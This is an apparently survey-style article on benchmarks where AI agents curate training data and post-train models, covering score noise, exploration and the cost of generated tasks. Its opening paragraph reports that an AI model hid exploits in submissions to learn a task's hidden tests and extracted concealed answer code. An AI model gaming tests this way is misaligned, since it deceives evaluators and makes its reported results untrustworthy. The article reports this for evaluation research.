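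A hidden test makes memorising the visible questions pointless and exposes overfitting that breaks no rules, which an audit would not flag. But the test must be private and isolated from the agent. The seven tests in PostTrainBench are all public, so hiding them from an agent with internet access would achieve little. Files on the agent's own machine may not be safe either. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted concealed source code that described the expected answer. An audit is still useful for catching violations such as unauthorised spending, which no test of the target model would reveal.

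### DataMaster: searching over data alone

DataMaster provides some evidence of how much an agent can achieve through data when it cannot change the training method. Du and colleagues define a data state, *D*, as the chosen sources together with the code that turns them into training inputs. The agent looks for the best one:

*D\* = argmax E(T, a₀, D)*, over all *D* in *Π_B(D₀)*

Here *T* is the task, *a₀* is the fixed learning algorithm and *E* is the resulting performance. The set *Π_B(D₀)* contains every data state the agent could reach from the starting state *D₀* within the budget *B*.

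DataMaster organises the search as a tree. A "red" node looks for outside datasets and adds them to a shared pool. A few "black" nodes then try different ways of selecting, cleaning and combining the data in the pool, and each one trains a model and gets a score. Depending on the result, the system either refines the same branch or searches for more data. A shared memory records what each node tried and the result.

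The system picks the next node *v* with a rule that balances success against novelty:

*Score(v) = Rᵥ / Nᵥ + c √(ln Nₚ / Nᵥ)*

*Rᵥ* is the branch's total reward so far, *Nᵥ* is the number of visits to it, and *Nₚ* is the number of visits to its parent. Suppose one branch has averaged 0.5 over four visits and another scored 0.4 on its only visit, with five visits to the parent. If *c* is 0.2, the scores are 0.63 and 0.65, so the system explores the less visited branch next. The system lowers *c* as the search proceeds. At 0.05, the scores are 0.53 and 0.46, so it picks the branch with the higher average.

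On PostTrainBench, Du and colleagues used only the smallest target model, allowed 12 hours and took a plain average of the seven tests, so their scores are not comparable with the official ones. DataMaster raised the average from 8.5% to 31.2%, closing 59% of the gap to the official model's 46.9%. It almost matched the official model on the medical test (34.9% against 35.8%) but was far behind on school arithmetic (49.4% against 87.0%). Du and colleagues highlight that it beat the official model on GPQA by 31.02% to 30.35%, a difference of three questions.

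Data alone can therefore produce a large gain, though some of it, too, probably comes from fixing the answer format. The experiment does not show that data matters more than method, although Du and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from a comparison with DataFlex. That system adjusts how training uses its data, and it scored 19.1%. By their description, DataFlex received the same curated dataset. If so, better data cannot explain DataMaster's 12-point lead. The paper's introduction gives the lead over the best rival as 19.8 points, but its results contradict this.

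DataMaster was also tested on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 contests from MLE-bench. With the modelling code fixed, the share of contests in which it won a medal rose from about 36% to 68%. Some of the rise may be due to having many tries, because the 68% counts the best submission anywhere in the search tree, while the 36% comes from a single starting solution. In a smaller experiment on ten contests, the full system won medals in nine. Without the shared memory, it won medals in five, no more than its starting solutions had. It won medals in eight without the search for outside data, and in seven without the nodes that refine the data. These differences are small for ten contests, except perhaps the one for memory.

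### Narrower tests of the same work

*InnovatorBench* (2025) tests agents on 20 tasks from language model research, such as building or filtering a dataset, designing a reward and changing the loss function. The agents showed promise on tasks that were mostly coding, but they struggled to change training algorithms and often didn't wait for long experiments to finish.

Agent² RL-Bench focuses on reinforcement learning, which agents on PostTrainBench mostly avoided. According to Gao and colleagues, agents have to design, write, debug and run a reinforcement learning pipeline within a fixed workspace and budget. That makes it a better test of this skill than PostTrainBench, where an agent can score well without trying reinforcement learning.

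### Which decision earned the score?

PostTrainBench is closer to real work than a benchmark with a fixed recipe. An agent has to notice when its training won't finish in time, fix broken configurations and decide whether another dataset would help more than another pass over the current one. But the final score reflects all these decisions together. In the last round of the logged HumanEval run, the agent used more data and made two passes over it instead of one, so the log doesn't show which change raised the score.

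The agent has the same problem while it works, since it needs to know what helped to choose its next experiment. *TrainExplorer* therefore splits the pipeline into parts and changes only one at a time, so the agent can compare each score with the one before the change. On the smallest target model, the system reached 37.8% with this restriction and 34.2% without it. This suggests the restriction is useful, although a difference this size on one target model could partly be noise. Changing one part at a time can miss improvements that need two changes together. For example, longer worked solutions may help only if the agent also raises the length limit on training examples.

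After a run, researchers could measure how much the agent's data and its training recipe each contributed. They would train the target model on the agent's data with a standard recipe, on standard data with the agent's recipe, and on standard data with the standard recipe. Suppose the standard combination scores 20, the agent's data alone raises this to 32, its recipe alone raises it to 24, and the two together reach 40. The data would then account for 12 points of the gain, the recipe for 4, and the remaining 4 would come from using them together. This would take three extra training runs for each task, plus repeats to measure the noise, but the agent would not have to repeat its work.

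## Whether agents learn from the results of their experiments

A final score doesn't show how an agent found its best dataset. The agent may have worked out why the target model was failing and fixed the cause. It may have tried many small variations on one idea and kept the best. Or it may have been lucky. Training and testing are both noisy, so the highest of ten scores looks like progress even if all ten datasets are equally good. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the agent on another problem, where an ability to diagnose failures is more likely to help than luck.

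Curation-Bench and RSIBench-Data both record every iteration, so researchers can check whether agents learn from their results. Curation-Bench concludes that agents explored too few kinds of data strategy, whereas RSIBench-Data concludes that they tried new strategies but did not improve reliably.

### Choosing 10,000 examples out of 665,000

In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues use LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that can answer questions about images (a vision-language model), as the main target model. The pool contains about 665,000 training examples in six groups. More than half come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Four other groups contain questions about book covers (OCR-VQA), text in photographs (TextVQA), and objects and their relationships (GQA and Visual Genome). The last group contains chats without images.

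The agent selects up to 10,000 examples. A fixed procedure trains the model on them and returns its scores on eight tests and their average. The agent has ten iterations, and an automatic check blocks any dataset that overlaps heavily with the test questions.

The target model averages 28.8 without this training and 37.1 after training on the whole pool. Random sets of 10,000 examples give 31.9 on average. Two published selection methods, ICONS and ARDS, reach 33.3 and 33.2. The four agents averaged between 32.8 and 33.7, roughly matching the published methods, although each agent's figure is the best of ten tries. The agents also ran experiments reliably, with fewer than ten crashes in more than 500 iterations, excluding those caused by outside incidents.

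Claude Code also did well at filtering DataComp's smallest pool of image-caption pairs. The resulting model averaged 0.166 over the 38 tests, compared with 0.147 for the best standard filter. Repeated runs varied by only about 0.004, so the gain is too large to be noise.

### Four labels and a ten-step run

Kang and colleagues wanted to know how the agents got these scores, so they labelled each iteration in four ways:

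- *New policy family*: the agent moves to a different kind of data strategy, for example from filtering by length to choosing examples by how the model learns from them.
- *Grounded*: the agent justifies the change with concrete evidence, such as test errors, earlier runs or published research.
- *Effective*: the change improves the score under the same budget and training procedure.
- *Shallow*: the agent makes a small reactive adjustment with a weak reason, such as adding more of whatever helped last time.

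Claude Opus 4.7 assigned the labels, and an iteration can have more than one. The highest-scoring agent ran on the same model, so the model was partly judging its own work. Kang and colleagues treat the labels as diagnostic notes, not established facts.

They print one typical run by Claude Code in full. A random sample scored 32.38 at the start.

| Iteration | What the agent tried | Score | Labels |
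|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Balance the groups, add text-reading examples, drop the chats | 33.06 | New family, grounded, effective |
| 2 | Balance the groups, pick the longest answers | 32.88 | New family, shallow |
| 3 | Balance the groups, restore 500 chats | 32.06 | Shallow |
| 4 | Take 2,000 from each image group | 33.23 | Effective, shallow |
| 5 | More GQA and Visual Genome, less COCO and OCR-VQA | 32.56 | Shallow |
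| 6 | 2,500 from COCO, 1,875 from each other image group | 33.63 | Grounded, effective |
| 7 | 3,000 from COCO, 1,750 from each other image group | 32.95 | Grounded |
| 8 | 2,000 from COCO, more text-reading examples | 33.70 | Grounded, effective |
| 9 | 1,500 from COCO, more OCR-VQA and Visual Genome | 33.02 | Grounded, shallow |
| 10 | 2,000 from COCO, more GQA and TextVQA | 33.74 | Grounded, effective |

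After the second iteration, the agent only adjusted how much data came from each source. It never looked at which examples within a group were useful.

The last three high scores, 33.63, 33.70 and 33.74, are within 0.11 of each other. Scores from random samples have a standard deviation of 0.3, so the "effective" labels on iterations 8 and 10 are very weak evidence of improvement. In another session, the agent changed only the random seed and the score fell from 33.12 to 32.32.

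Five of the ten scores were new highs for the run. If the same scores had come in a random order, at least five would have been new highs about 9% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of steady improvement. The scores are also hard for the agent to learn from, because much of the movement came from a single test. At iteration 3, the average fell by 0.82 points, and MMMU, a set of college-level questions, accounted for 0.71 of that.

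The agents' notes also often stated goals, such as filtering out low-quality examples or increasing diversity, without tying the next change to a measurement. Kang and colleagues call this "vibe optimization".

### Advice, rules and a better policy

Kang and colleagues then changed the scaffold to see whether guidance would make Claude Code explore more. Two versions offered optional advice, one through a list of data strategies and the other through a library of short research paper summaries. Two others imposed rules. One required the agent to write down evidence, a hypothesis and an expected effect before each change. The other required it to choose a published method, explain why it applied and adapt it into working code.

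| Guidance | New family | Grounded | Effective | Shallow | Mean score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 57% | 30% | 47% | 33.7 | 34.0 |
| Optional strategies | 43% | 51% | 23% | 46% | 33.8 | 34.0 |
| Optional papers | 38% | 70% | 27% | 37% | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| Required evidence | 34% | 91% | 23% | 9% | 32.9 | 33.3 |
| Required adaptation | 67% | 100% | 20% | 0% | 34.0 | 34.9 |

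Optional advice had little effect on scores. The agent mentioned more strategies in its plans but still implemented easy ones, such as new proportions or length limits. Kang and colleagues consider this reasonable behaviour over a short run. A small edit to a working recipe has a fair chance of a small gain, while a new method takes more effort and may fail.

Requiring a published method changed what the agent did, but the labels overstate how much it learned to explore. The rules made it rotate among four categories of method, which pushes it towards new families. Citing a paper also counts as evidence, so an agent that followed the rules would almost automatically be labelled "grounded". The scores are better evidence, but their mean rose by only 0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 0.8 between sessions. The case for this scaffold therefore depends largely on the session that reached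 34.9.

In that session, the agent first adapted five published methods, including removing near-duplicates and having a language model rate the examples, and all five scored below a random sample. On its sixth try, it measured the untrained model's loss on 50,000 examples and selected the 10,000 with the highest loss, meaning those whose answers the model predicted worst. The overall score rose to 33.71, but scores on two of the tests got worse. The agent suspected that some high-loss examples were noisy or corrupt.

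The agent tried examples of medium difficulty, which scored 31.99, and then a more varied selection of high-loss ones, which scored 33.70. On the ninth iteration, it went back to the highest-loss examples but first removed the 5% whose answers had the most extreme loss. This scored 34.86, and the last iteration scored 33.72.

Here the agent does seem to have learned from its results. It noticed a side effect, proposed a cause and eventually found a change that fitted the explanation. Luck is also unlikely to explain why high-loss examples did well in general. All four selections of this kind scored at least 33.70. Their test scores on MMBench were between 53.8 and 57.8, while no other selection in the five sessions with printed test scores reached 52. Luck is harder to rule out for the peak of 34.86, because the three similar selections all stayed close to 33.7.

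The scaffolds ranked in the same order when the experiment was repeated with Codex, using one session per scaffold. Requiring a published method raised the best score from 33.53 to 34.28 and increased the number of iterations with a new policy family from three to nine. Requiring written evidence lowered the best score to 32.96.

Kang and colleagues don't establish why written evidence lowered the scores. One likely reason is that this rule also asked for a minimal change each time. In the best iteration of one Claude session, the agent moved 200 of the 10,000 examples from book covers to COCO. It predicted a gain of 0.1 to 0.3 points and got 0.2, well within the noise. The agent's note also gave the wrong figure for an earlier MMMU score, 26.0 instead of the 28.7 listed in the results. A model that only checks whether a note cites evidence could still label such an iteration as grounded.

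Written evidence isn't necessarily harmful, however. In another task, the agent could use a separate model to rewrite examples, and it had to read individual wrong answers before each change. With the best of three rewriting models, it scored 34.1 after ten iterations and 34.7 after twenty. The rewriting tool makes the comparison unfair, but individual failures may give an agent more useful information than an average score does.

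Average results also kept rising as Kang and colleagues extended the sessions from ten iterations to 50. Some of that rise would happen without any learning. If every dataset were equally good and scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3, the best of 50 would still beat the best of ten by about 0.2 points on average.

### RSIBench-Data and its loop

Curation-Bench supplies a pool of data and mostly tests how well agents select from it. In RSIBench-Data, the agent has to create training examples that teach a missing skill. Meng and colleagues give it a description of the target test, example tasks or code repositories, and information about how the untrained target model fails. The agent may use test results to diagnose failures but may not train on the test material.

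In attempt *t*, the agent *R* uses this starting evidence *S* and the history *H* of earlier attempts to produce a dataset *Dₜ* and a choice of approved training settings *cₜ*. A shared service then trains the target model:

*(Dₜ, cₜ) = R(S, H)*

*Mₜ = Train(M₀, Dₜ; cₜ)*

Each attempt starts from the same model, *M₀*, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. A separate service tests the resulting model in a sealed environment and returns the score, errors, costs and records of what the model did. Every agent can ask Claude Opus 4.8 to write example solutions, so differences between agents come mainly from how they use it. At the end, the agent picks one checkpoint for an official evaluation.

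Meng and colleagues tested four agents on six benchmarks, running each of the 24 combinations once. Agents had 16 hours and $500 of training services per run. Three of the benchmarks involve repairing software, and the others are GPQA, AIME 2026 and a test of command-line work.

A later attempt beat the first in 14 of the 24 runs. In 23 runs, the agent continued after reaching its highest score. Of these, 18 ended with a lower-scoring attempt and 5 only matched the peak. Meng and colleagues conclude that agents can make useful discoveries but don't consistently turn further feedback into improvements.

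### How much chance would produce

Suppose that all the attempts in a run are equally good and their scores differ only through noise. If there are *n* attempts and no ties, each has the same chance of scoring highest, so the probability that a later one beats the first is:

*P = 1 − 1/n*

By chance alone, at least one later attempt would beat the first in 75% of runs with four attempts and 80% of runs with five. The 24 runs had between 2 and 15 usable attempts, with a median of 4.5, so chance would put a later attempt ahead in about 16 to 20 of them. This happened in 14. Ties may explain the shortfall, because many of the scores are low whole percentages and a tie leaves the first attempt as the best. Either way, the result is no evidence that the agents learned from feedback.

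The result for the 23 runs is even less informative. A peak is the highest score in a run, so an agent that continues past it can only end at or below that score. However, only one of the 24 runs ended on a new high, whereas chance would produce between four and eight such runs under the same assumptions.

The agents may have finished below their best scores because of when they stopped, rather than because they got worse. Half of the runs took less than 6.6 hours and had training costs below $63, so most agents probably stopped by choice. An agent that continues after every success and stops after a failure will finish at or below its best score, no matter how well it learns.

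The size of the gains is more revealing. In Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, the central problem is that picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to pick a score with a lucky error. If *K* equally good candidates have independent errors with a standard deviation of *σ*, the expected gain from the first score to the best is:

*Expected gain = σκ_K*

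Here *κ_K* is the average maximum of *K* random draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four draws. Suppose any two checkpoints are equally good, but on 30 of 100 questions only one of them is right. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, which makes *σ* about 3.9. With four attempts, chance would produce an average gain of 4 points.

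On GPQA, which used 100 questions, the median gain from first to best attempt was 4 points. All four agents beat their first attempt, but noise could easily account for the gains. Claude Code with Sonnet 5 produced a checkpoint that scored 64% during its search but 52% in the official evaluation, below the untrained model's 61%. Both evaluations used the same questions, so the drop shows how much a score can change when the same checkpoint is retested, rather than overfitting to those questions.

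Noise is not a plausible explanation for the gains on AIME, where the median was 25 points. Sonnet 5 never exceeded 15% in its first eight usable attempts, then reached 55.0% and 55.8%, and later attempts stayed between 47.5% and 55.8%. In the official evaluation, the selected checkpoint scored 49.2%, against 30% for the untrained model. The agent had clearly found a better strategy, but we can't tell from the scores which part of it mattered or whether the eight failures helped the agent think of it. The early attempts also scored far below the untrained model, so about half of the rise only brought the model back to its untrained score.

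In one run on SWE-bench Pro, one of the software tests, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3%, 4%, 6%, 6%, 8% and 7% before reaching its peak of 9%. Each change was only one or two tasks out of 100, so no single change proves that the agent was learning. But fewer than 3% of random orderings of the first six scores would rise as steadily. That suggests learning, although Meng and colleagues chose this run as an illustration from a set of 24, and one in 24 could look this orderly by chance.

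Hu and Tang measured the effect of noise directly in simpler loops, where language models rewrote their own instructions. They tested every candidate on 600 extra questions that the loop never used. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals were real improvements, depending on the setting. When a loop used 16 questions to choose among candidates, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the score on the extra questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Most of these models were small, so stronger agents may make fewer harmful proposals, but they face the same statistical problem.

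Stricter rules for accepting a change did not reliably help. Hu and Tang tried several, including one that required a candidate to win on two separate halves of the questions. Over whole runs, none beat the simple rule of keeping whichever candidate scored higher. A stricter rule can reject candidates that scored well by luck, but it also rejects some good ones and doesn't make the proposals any better.

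### What stronger runs had in common

Meng and colleagues reviewed the runs and found four patterns that went with higher scores. In the stronger runs, agents correctly diagnosed the missing skill and checked their training examples by running programs or comparing several answers. They also taught the behaviour that the test required, and they kept their best checkpoint when later attempts failed.

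Training data that matched the required behaviour made the largest visible difference. On SWE-bench Verified, the target model scored 39% when trained only on the final action in each example. It scored 8% and 9% with two variants of the dataset, one of which trained it on every turn. That gap is too large to be noise. On SWE-bench Pro, the agent taught its model to review its changes and submit them. The model scored 7% when trained on made-up submission steps and 9% when trained on steps from real successful attempts, a difference of only two tasks that could be noise.

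These patterns suggest what to test next, but they don't show what caused the improvements. Meng and colleagues point out that training settings changed along with the data. The diagnosis pattern is also partly circular, since the main sign that an agent had found the right skill to teach was that its score went up.

Keeping the best checkpoint protects the final result but doesn't improve the research. In all 12 runs on GPQA, AIME and the command-line test, the agent selected a checkpoint with its highest search score, so later failures didn't affect what it submitted. On the command-line test, agents still spent between $24 and $97 on further work after reaching their highest score.

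### A model that tried to improve itself

In a separate experiment, Meng and colleagues used Kimi K2.6 as both researcher agent and target model. The agent ran in Claude Code and had 20 hours and $2,000 to improve the model on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. It could again use Opus 4.8 to write example solutions.

The untouched model scored 33%. The agent made seven attempts:

| Attempt | Training data | Score |
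|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 successful software repairs, long training | Stopped before testing |
| 2 | The same recipe, shorter training | 8% |
| 3 | 300 new examples with short solutions, after fixing a conversion error | 10% |
| 4 | Longer solutions and gentler training settings | 21% |
| 5 | Ten of the untouched model's own successes | 16% |
| 6 | One very short example and a single training step | 22% |
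| 7 | The 300 examples again, in a new format | 21% |

The agent used some of its results. After scoring 8%, it inspected the data and found that its conversion program had dropped the messages containing tool outputs. It fixed the error, and after further changes the score rose to 21%, though most of this progress came from correcting its own mistakes.

Attempt 6 was a good experiment. To test whether training itself was causing the damage, the agent trained the model so little that almost nothing should have changed. The result was 22%, the best of any checkpoint, so the agent selected it.

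The nearly unchanged model from attempt 6 scored 22%, so the longer training in attempts 4 and 7 may have done no further harm. The 11-point gap between that score and the untouched model's 33% could come from a difference in how the service runs trained and untrained models, or partly from noise, since two independent scores on 100 tasks can differ that much about one time in twelve. Meng and colleagues suggest instead that Kimi was already a capable model and that the agent wasn't good enough to find data that would improve it. Running the untouched model and the one from attempt 6 several times each would help decide between these explanations.

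### Changing the results that agents see

A more direct test of whether an agent learns from feedback is to give it false feedback, or none. If its performance stays the same, it wasn't using the results. Curation-Bench and RSIBench-Data don't include this test, but researchers have tried it in biology.

In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) had models choose which genes to switch off in a cell to produce a desired effect. Each model picked 128 genes per round for five rounds and received the results after each round. In a second version, the researchers shuffled the results so that they no longer matched the genes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 53 useful genes with true results and 54 with shuffled ones. It seems to have relied on prior knowledge about genes and ignored the experimental results.

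Newer models are better at learning from results. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) reports that, in similar experiments, every language model tested performed worse when it couldn't see which earlier choices had succeeded. A smaller model trained specifically to adapt to such results still used them more effectively.

Using feedback within a run doesn't guarantee a better final result, though. Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, replayed 36 sets of protein experiments. A language model could edit a program that predicts protein properties and choose which proteins to measure next, with 96 new measurements in each of six rounds. Repeated feedback did not detectably beat a single recommendation at the start. Giving the model full control did not detectably beat random changes either, although the results were too imprecise to show that the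 two were equally good. In exploratory comparisons, the model's changes to the program did help when a fixed rule chose the measurements, but the experiment gives no sign that its advice improved as results came in.

Agents can also notice a result and fail to act on it. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers removed the data that supported the correct answer to a question. Claude agents often reported that the remaining data didn't support an answer, and then gave the original answer anyway. They still earned 77% of the credit. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent that proposed a chemical structure, saw that its predicted signal didn't match the measurement, and kept the structure as its final answer. Written notes are therefore weak evidence of learning, because an agent can describe a result correctly and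 then ignore it when making its next decision.

### Too little exploration or unreliable improvement

The two benchmarks' measures can rank the same runs in opposite orders. The Curation-Bench session that discovered high-loss examples began with five failures and ended more than a point below its peak, so by RSIBench-Data's measure it did not improve reliably. The session that adjusted proportions over ten steps ended on its highest score, so it did well by that measure. But its gains were too small to separate from noise, while the first session found a better kind of policy.

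Poor exploration and poor reliability also need different remedies. An agent that keeps adjusting one recipe may need a rule that forces it to try something else. An agent that changes direction often but gains nothing may need repeated tests, a better diagnosis or a reason to stop. In the AIME run, the agent showed both problems in turn. It made eight weak attempts before changing strategy, then several more that brought no further gain.

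Human data from *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) help to show how much exploration is normal. *TraceML* collected the version histories of 4,465 pieces of work by people in 134 Kaggle contests. For seven contests, it compared these with the work of two agents, Codex and a search system named MLEvolve, both running on GPT-5.4-mini. A change counted as a pivot if it altered the underlying model, the representation of the data, the training objective or the method of validation.

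People pivoted in 25% of their changes, Codex in 9% and MLEvolve in 58%. Like the agents on Curation-Bench, Codex mostly adjusted solutions it already had. MLEvolve pivoted most often, but the improvements and setbacks that followed cancelled out, whereas improvements outnumbered setbacks when people pivoted. Both agents used the same language model, so the large difference between them must come from their scaffolds.

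The top human competitors also returned to an earlier approach in 9% of the versions where this was possible, and 78% of those returns ended with a better score than the earlier version had. Codex returned to an earlier approach only once in all its runs, although it could recover from a bad score by making further adjustments. MLEvolve never returned to one. Keeping the best checkpoint, as agents did in RSIBench-Data, saves the result of an earlier idea without developing the idea any further.

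Yan and colleagues then gave Codex a short planning prompt based on human practice. The prompt brought the habits it listed closer to human levels and raised scores in some contests, but Codex still distributed its effort differently from people overall. The comparison is limited because people worked for weeks and the agents for 12 hours, the model was small, and public notebooks don't record everything a person tried.

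*FML-bench* (2026) compares six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. Agents that settled on a good approach early and explored in a focused direction tended to do better, while the diversity of their solutions was not associated with performance. This is only a correlation, and early success may simply reflect an easier task or a better first idea. Still, it is a reason not to treat the share of new policy families as a score by itself.

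Stronger models may also need fewer rules to make them explore. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) examines the work of Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 on machine-learning tasks. In a light scaffold that left the search to the model, the agents tried rare techniques, gradually shifted towards improving performance, and reused their earlier code and checkpoints. The scaffold experiment on Curation-Bench used Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, so its finding that agents explore only under strict rules may not hold for newer models.

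## Scoring each piece of data without a training run

Training a model on a dataset gives one score for the whole dataset, which is a poor measure of any single example. In Yuan and colleagues' tool-use task, the best agents' gain of about 11 points averages about 0.0007 points per example over a full dataset of 16,000 examples, far less than the 0.05 points that one test question is worth.

A second benchmark with the same name, *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), scores agents on single samples and involves no training. Luo and colleagues argue that this is how the data industry works, because customers commission, accept and pay for data one sample at a time and reject unsuitable samples before training. Each sample in the benchmark is an executable task with an instruction, a computing environment and a verifier (a program that checks the result).

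In *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 47,678 public tasks, screened them for quality, solvability and difficulty, and kept 127. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people who build or use training tasks. The interviewees most wanted verifiers that a model cannot cheat, followed by tasks of suitable difficulty.

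Difficulty matters because reinforcement learning often compares several attempts at the same task and favours whatever the successful ones did. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare. In *SpeechGym* (2026), a training environment for voice agents, 84% of the groups of attempts were useless for this reason, and in nearly all of those groups every attempt failed. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026) reports that a model trained on programming problems of suitable difficulty solved 68.6% of its test problems, compared with 52.2% after training on randomly chosen problems.

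### One episode, step by step

Luo and colleagues picked 24 existing tasks by hand, eight from each of three collections covering command-line work, scientific computing and office workflows. An episode starts from one of these tasks and has five steps:

1. The target model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempts the original task six times.
2. An analyst model, Claude Opus 5, reads the records of those attempts and writes a hidden list of behaviours that the target model showed.
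3. The agent being tested receives the original task and the six records, but not the list. It has 45 minutes to write one new task for the same collection. It may test drafts on the target model but may not call any other model.
4. The target model attempts the new task six times, and the task's own verifier grades the attempts.
5. A judge, also Claude Opus 5, looks for defects in the task and checks which of the listed behaviours came up in the new attempts. It has to quote the record for each one.

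The analyst has to describe each behaviour generally enough that it could appear in a different task. "Confused one exemption date" is too specific. It would be acceptable to write that the target model settles a conflict between two sources by comparing their timestamps, when it should check whether one explicitly replaces the other.

The 24 lists contain 125 behaviours. Of these, 86 are failures that made one of the target model's attempts fail, and 20 are mistakes it recovered from. The other 19 are points it handled correctly every time, but where a tempting alternative would have failed.

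### The scoring rule

The score for an episode is a product of three terms:

*score = gate × difficulty × quality*

The gate is 0 if the task has any of eight defects, and 1 otherwise:

- The verifier doesn't check whether the answer is right.
- The solver can get the answer without doing the work.
- Nothing can pass the verifier.
- The task is the original with only surface details changed.
- The agent copied the task from somewhere else.
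- The agent called a forbidden model.
- The agent delivered something other than exactly one complete task.
- The task duplicates another one from the same run.

Difficulty is 1 if the target model's pass rate is between 0.125 and 0.75, and 0 otherwise. With six attempts, this means one to four successes. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) describes a similar filter for navigation agents, which keeps the episodes that an agent completes two or three times out of five.

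Quality depends on how many of the *N* behaviours on the hidden list the new task brought out:

*quality = min(1, behaviours covered / ⌈0.6N⌉)*

The brackets mean rounding up. Before applying the formula, the judge drops any behaviour that could not have come up because of something other than the task's design. Luo and colleagues set the target at 60% because one new task can hardly bring out every behaviour without repeating the original. In an early run, every task that covered the full list failed the gate for being a copy.

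In one of the original tasks, the target model has to find an urgent email from a customer and post a summary to a Slack channel. It succeeded in all six attempts, so it had nothing to learn from the task. Kimi K3 kept the simulated workplace and the tools but turned the job into a shift handover. The target model now has to read ten alert emails and list the critical incidents that no later email reports as resolved.

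The target model succeeded in two of six attempts, so the task's difficulty is 1. The judge found no defects, so the gate is also 1. If the hidden list has five behaviours, as 20 of the 24 lists do, a task needs to cover three for full quality. This task earned full quality, so its score is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If it had covered only two of five behaviours, it would have scored 0.67. If the target model had succeeded five times, the task would have scored 0 regardless of how many behaviours it covered.

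### Difficulty is the bottleneck

Luo and colleagues tested five agents, each with two episodes per original task, and none averaged above 0.2. Only 15% to 25% of each agent's tasks had a pass rate within the band. Among the tasks that also passed the gate, average quality ranged from 0.70 to 0.97.

Kimi K3's results show that difficulty matters far more than coverage. Perfect coverage would have raised its average score from 0.184 to only about 0.19. Getting every task into the difficulty band would have raised it to about 0.87, assuming the additional tasks passed the gate and covered the list as often as the others did.

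The agents knew how many successes were required and had a command for running a draft on the target model, but they used the command badly. Luo and colleagues read the agents' records and found several recurring mistakes. Agents spent most of the session studying the target model's attempts and didn't work on the task's difficulty until the last few minutes. They tested a draft once, made one large change and submitted the result without retesting it. Some added a condition that made the task hard, then explained it in the instructions, which made the task easy again.

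A single test is a poor guide to a task's difficulty. If the target model solves a task 30% of the time, it will fail a single test 70% of the time, and an agent that responds by making the task much easier may overshoot the band. But some agents had little chance to run more tests. One original physics task gives the solver five hours, while the agent has 45 minutes to write its replacement. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote an optics task with a 20-minute limit, which the target model solved three times out of six. Agents may do better with more time, since Kimi K3 scored much higher in a longer session.

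A system from Meta, described in *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), had similar trouble with a simpler kind of item. An agent wrote questions about computer science papers, and the system accepted a question only if a large model answered it well and a small model did clearly worse. Each accepted question took 6.6 rounds on average, and 80% of the failed rounds produced a question that was too easy for the small model. The agent produced accepted questions for about 2,800 of more than 10,000 papers.

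The band is also a rough measure. With six attempts per task, it rejects one in eight tasks with a true pass rate of 50% and 83% of tasks with a true pass rate of 3%. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees would accept a task that a model solves only 2% to 3% of the time, so a laboratory that can run 64 or 128 attempts per task might have a use for some of the tasks that scored zero for being too hard.

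### Why agents stay close to the original

Copying most of the original adds almost nothing to the training data, though it is tempting because it helps with both difficulty and quality. A close copy keeps the structure that brought out the listed behaviours, and its pass rate will probably be similar, so it is likely to fall in the band if the target model sometimes solved the original.

The gate catches copies partly with a program that lists every difference between a task's instructions and the original's. The task fails if every difference is a renaming, if its verifier matches the original's apart from names and comments, or if a reference solution file is identical. Luo and colleagues added this comparison after the judge had excused several tasks in which only the nouns had changed. Six of eight such tasks shared between 74% and 94% of the original's words.

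In less obvious cases, the judge decides whether someone who had solved the original would have anything new to work out. Shared wording alone doesn't count against a task. GLM-5.3 wrote a task that repeated 62% of the original's words but added date calculations, a rule for conflicting limits, and debts that the solver had to work out from two sources. It passed, and the target model solved it in four of six attempts.

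DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was writing tasks for itself, wrote 48 tasks, of which 12 fell in the band. That was more than any other agent, but only five of the 12 passed the gate. The other four agents together lost only two of their 37 in-band tasks at the gate. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to DeepSeek staying too close to the original tasks. They found that agents could avoid this by keeping the setting and tools and adding a new constraint, as Kimi K3 did with the alert emails, but no agent did so consistently.

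### What a usable task costs

A usable task is one that lands in the band and passes the gate. Its cost includes the agent's failed sessions:

| Agent | Cost per session | Usable tasks from 48 sessions | Cost per usable task | Minutes per usable task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $0.50 | 5 | $4.81 | 410 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | $1.53 | 7 | $10.49 | 283 |
| Kimi K3 | $2.23 | 9 | $11.88 | 244 |
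| GLM-5.3 | $3.50 | 9 | $18.69 | 258 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | $5.77 | 10 | $27.69 | 202 |

Luo and colleagues estimated GLM-5.3's costs as if its cache had worked as well as it did for other agents. The cache, which should have lowered the price, never worked, so the sessions actually cost $746.55 in total, or about $83 per usable task.

Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually sells for $200 to $2,000. Comparing the agents' costs with that price favours the agents, because they started from a finished task and because a commercial price also covers quality control and the seller's margin. The agents' costs also exclude the judge and all use of the target model. Kimi K3 needed more than five sessions per usable task, which adds about 32 official attempts by the target model.

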